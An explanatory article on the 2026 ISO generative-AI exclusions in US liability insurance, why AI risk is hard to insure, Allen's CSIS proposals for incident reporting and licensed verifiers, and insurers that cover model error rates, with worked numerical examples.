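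In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI came into use in the United States. They are the work of the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts the standard forms most American insurers build on. The three main versions change general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or harms someone through what it publishes:

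| Form | Claims it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Claims under completed-operations cover, for harm that appears after a job is finished |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. That definition includes every language model, however accurate, and the form has no exception for a model that the firm has tested or whose work a person has checked.

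The scope of "arising out of" is uncertain. If an engineer asks a model to tidy up an installation manual and a customer is later hurt, the insurer could say the injury arose out of generative AI, and the firm could say it arose out of the engineer's design. Lyons expects disputes of this kind. Some insurers' own wording is broader. W.R. Berkley has proposed wording that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation that AI was used might be enough to exclude a claim.

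The exclusions have spread quickly. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers have applied to use them and that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April 2026. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes 4,078 records of the exclusions, 3,955 of which involve types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. Rosanes (2026) reported in September, in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, that many general liability policies already included the exclusion. However, an approved filing doesn't always lead to an exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

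For many uses of a language model, the errors-and-omissions policy matters more, because a wrong total or bad advice usually costs a client money without injuring anyone, and general liability insurance might not have paid for that in the first place. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through errors-and-omissions policies too. Some British insurers are instead stating expressly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

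### How much of the retreat is due to opacity

An insurer sets a premium by multiplying how often it expects claims by their average size, then adding an amount for expenses and uncertainty. The insurer doesn't need to know how a language model works to do this, just as a car insurer doesn't need to know how drivers' brains work.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, judged generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. It found that AI failed three, came under strain on five and passed one. Allen's paper lists two of the failures as the largest possible loss and information asymmetry. It identifies the third as the frequency of losses in one passage and as their average size in another.

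Information asymmetry between an insurer and its client is mostly a separate problem from the opacity of language models. The insurer can't see which models the client uses, what work it uses them for, or whether it carries out the checks it describes. The insurer still wouldn't know these things if researchers could explain every weight in the model. The client could tell the insurer, but has a reason to make its controls sound better than they are.

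Gallagher Re says insurers can't evaluate the leading models because developers restrict access to some of their most powerful systems and many public benchmarks no longer separate the top models. This problem, too, comes from a lack of access and good tests, which an insurer could overcome without any advance in interpretability.

Other obstacles have little to do with what anyone can see:

- *Missing loss data.* Insurers have decades of records on warehouse fires and few on AI errors. Allen's examples of AI losses run from 812 Canadian dollars, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. He treats them as one kind of failure, which overstates the problem. The list also includes $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals using a deepfake. Neither a fraud nor a copyright settlement says anything about what a misread invoice costs.
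- *Unclear liability.* The European Union withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. In the United Kingdom, an injured person generally has to prove negligence, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care with AI.
- *Many clients failing at once.* A single fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders together.

Correlated losses would remain a problem even if insurers knew the odds exactly. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its yearly bill will exceed $18 million less than once a century. If all the firms use one model and fail together, the average is still $10 million a year, but about once a century the insurer must pay $1 billion. It would need far larger reserves to sell the same policies.

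A better understanding of models might show insurers which faults different customers share and help them make early estimates of failure rates for uses with no claims history. It wouldn't show them how a client uses the model, what an error costs or what a court will decide. An exclusion is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular model is reliable. A firm with an excellent model and careful checks can receive the same exclusion as a careless firm.

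### Allen's four remedies

The CSIS paper proposes four measures for the United States:

1. A national database of AI incidents. Firms would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, while a law would require reports of severe failures in health care and critical infrastructure.
2. A working group of state and federal officials to recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the resulting gaps and set a deadline for insurers to state, for each type of policy, whether it covers AI.
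3. A government backstop for catastrophes, based on American nuclear insurance. Companies would bear the first losses, an industry fund the next and the government only what lay beyond.
4. Licensed independent organisations to verify AI systems against published standards.

The database and the verifiers would do most to help others forecast a model's failures. To give a failure rate, the database would need figures on use as well as on failure, because forty reports of misread invoices could come from 1,000 invoices or from 10 million. Verification directly addresses the insurer's inability to see what clients do. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers from July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, also sponsored Allen's research.

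Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop around for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio forbid verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The share ban removes one conflict of interest, but verifiers would still depend on their clients for fees.

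Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, doubt the problem will last. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as one did for cyberattacks. However, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and a firm choosing a model today needs cover for next year.

### Insurers that cover performance

A few insurers already sell cover for a model's mistakes. Munich Re has offered a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the client agree on a target accuracy or error rate for one defined use, and the policy pays if the model performs worse. Armilla covers underperformance and invented answers, with limits of up to $25 million per client. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, but only if the client's system is certified against a standard for AI agents and outside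 testers retest it every quarter.

These insurers assess a model much as a careful buyer would, by defining the job, testing the model on it and testing again. They also put a price on the risk that the error rate will rise after testing. In an invented example, a trial shows that a model misreads 2% of a firm's invoices. The insurer agrees to pay $200 for each error above a rate of 3%, in a year with 50,000 invoices. If the rate rises to 5%, the model will make 2,500 errors. The firm bears the $300,000 cost of the first 1,500, and the insurer pays $200,000 for the other 1,000.

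The expected claim is $20,000 if the chance of such a year is 10%, and $60,000 if it is 30%. A large trial can measure the 2% error rate quite precisely, but it provides almost no evidence about which chance is right, because that depends on future updates, new kinds of invoice and how soon the firm would notice a decline. An insurer therefore has good reason to ask for a pinned version, a narrow description of the work and regular retesting. A firm that has logged its failures by type and cost can also supply some of the loss data that insurers lack.

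Insurance based on an error rate doesn't protect against a single disastrous error. If the model in the example misread only 1% of invoices, but one of those errors sent $1 million to a fraudster, the policy would pay nothing.

Such cover is also harder to get for a rented model. A generative AI extension that AXA XL launched in 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Allen's paper explains that an insurer can check the training data and testing of a model its client controls, but not those of a model the client rents. Most buyers rent. They can still limit the damage by restricting what the model can do on its own. If a firm's payment software requires a person to approve any transfer above $5,000, a misread invoice cannot cost the firm more than that unless that person approves it, whatever caused the error.
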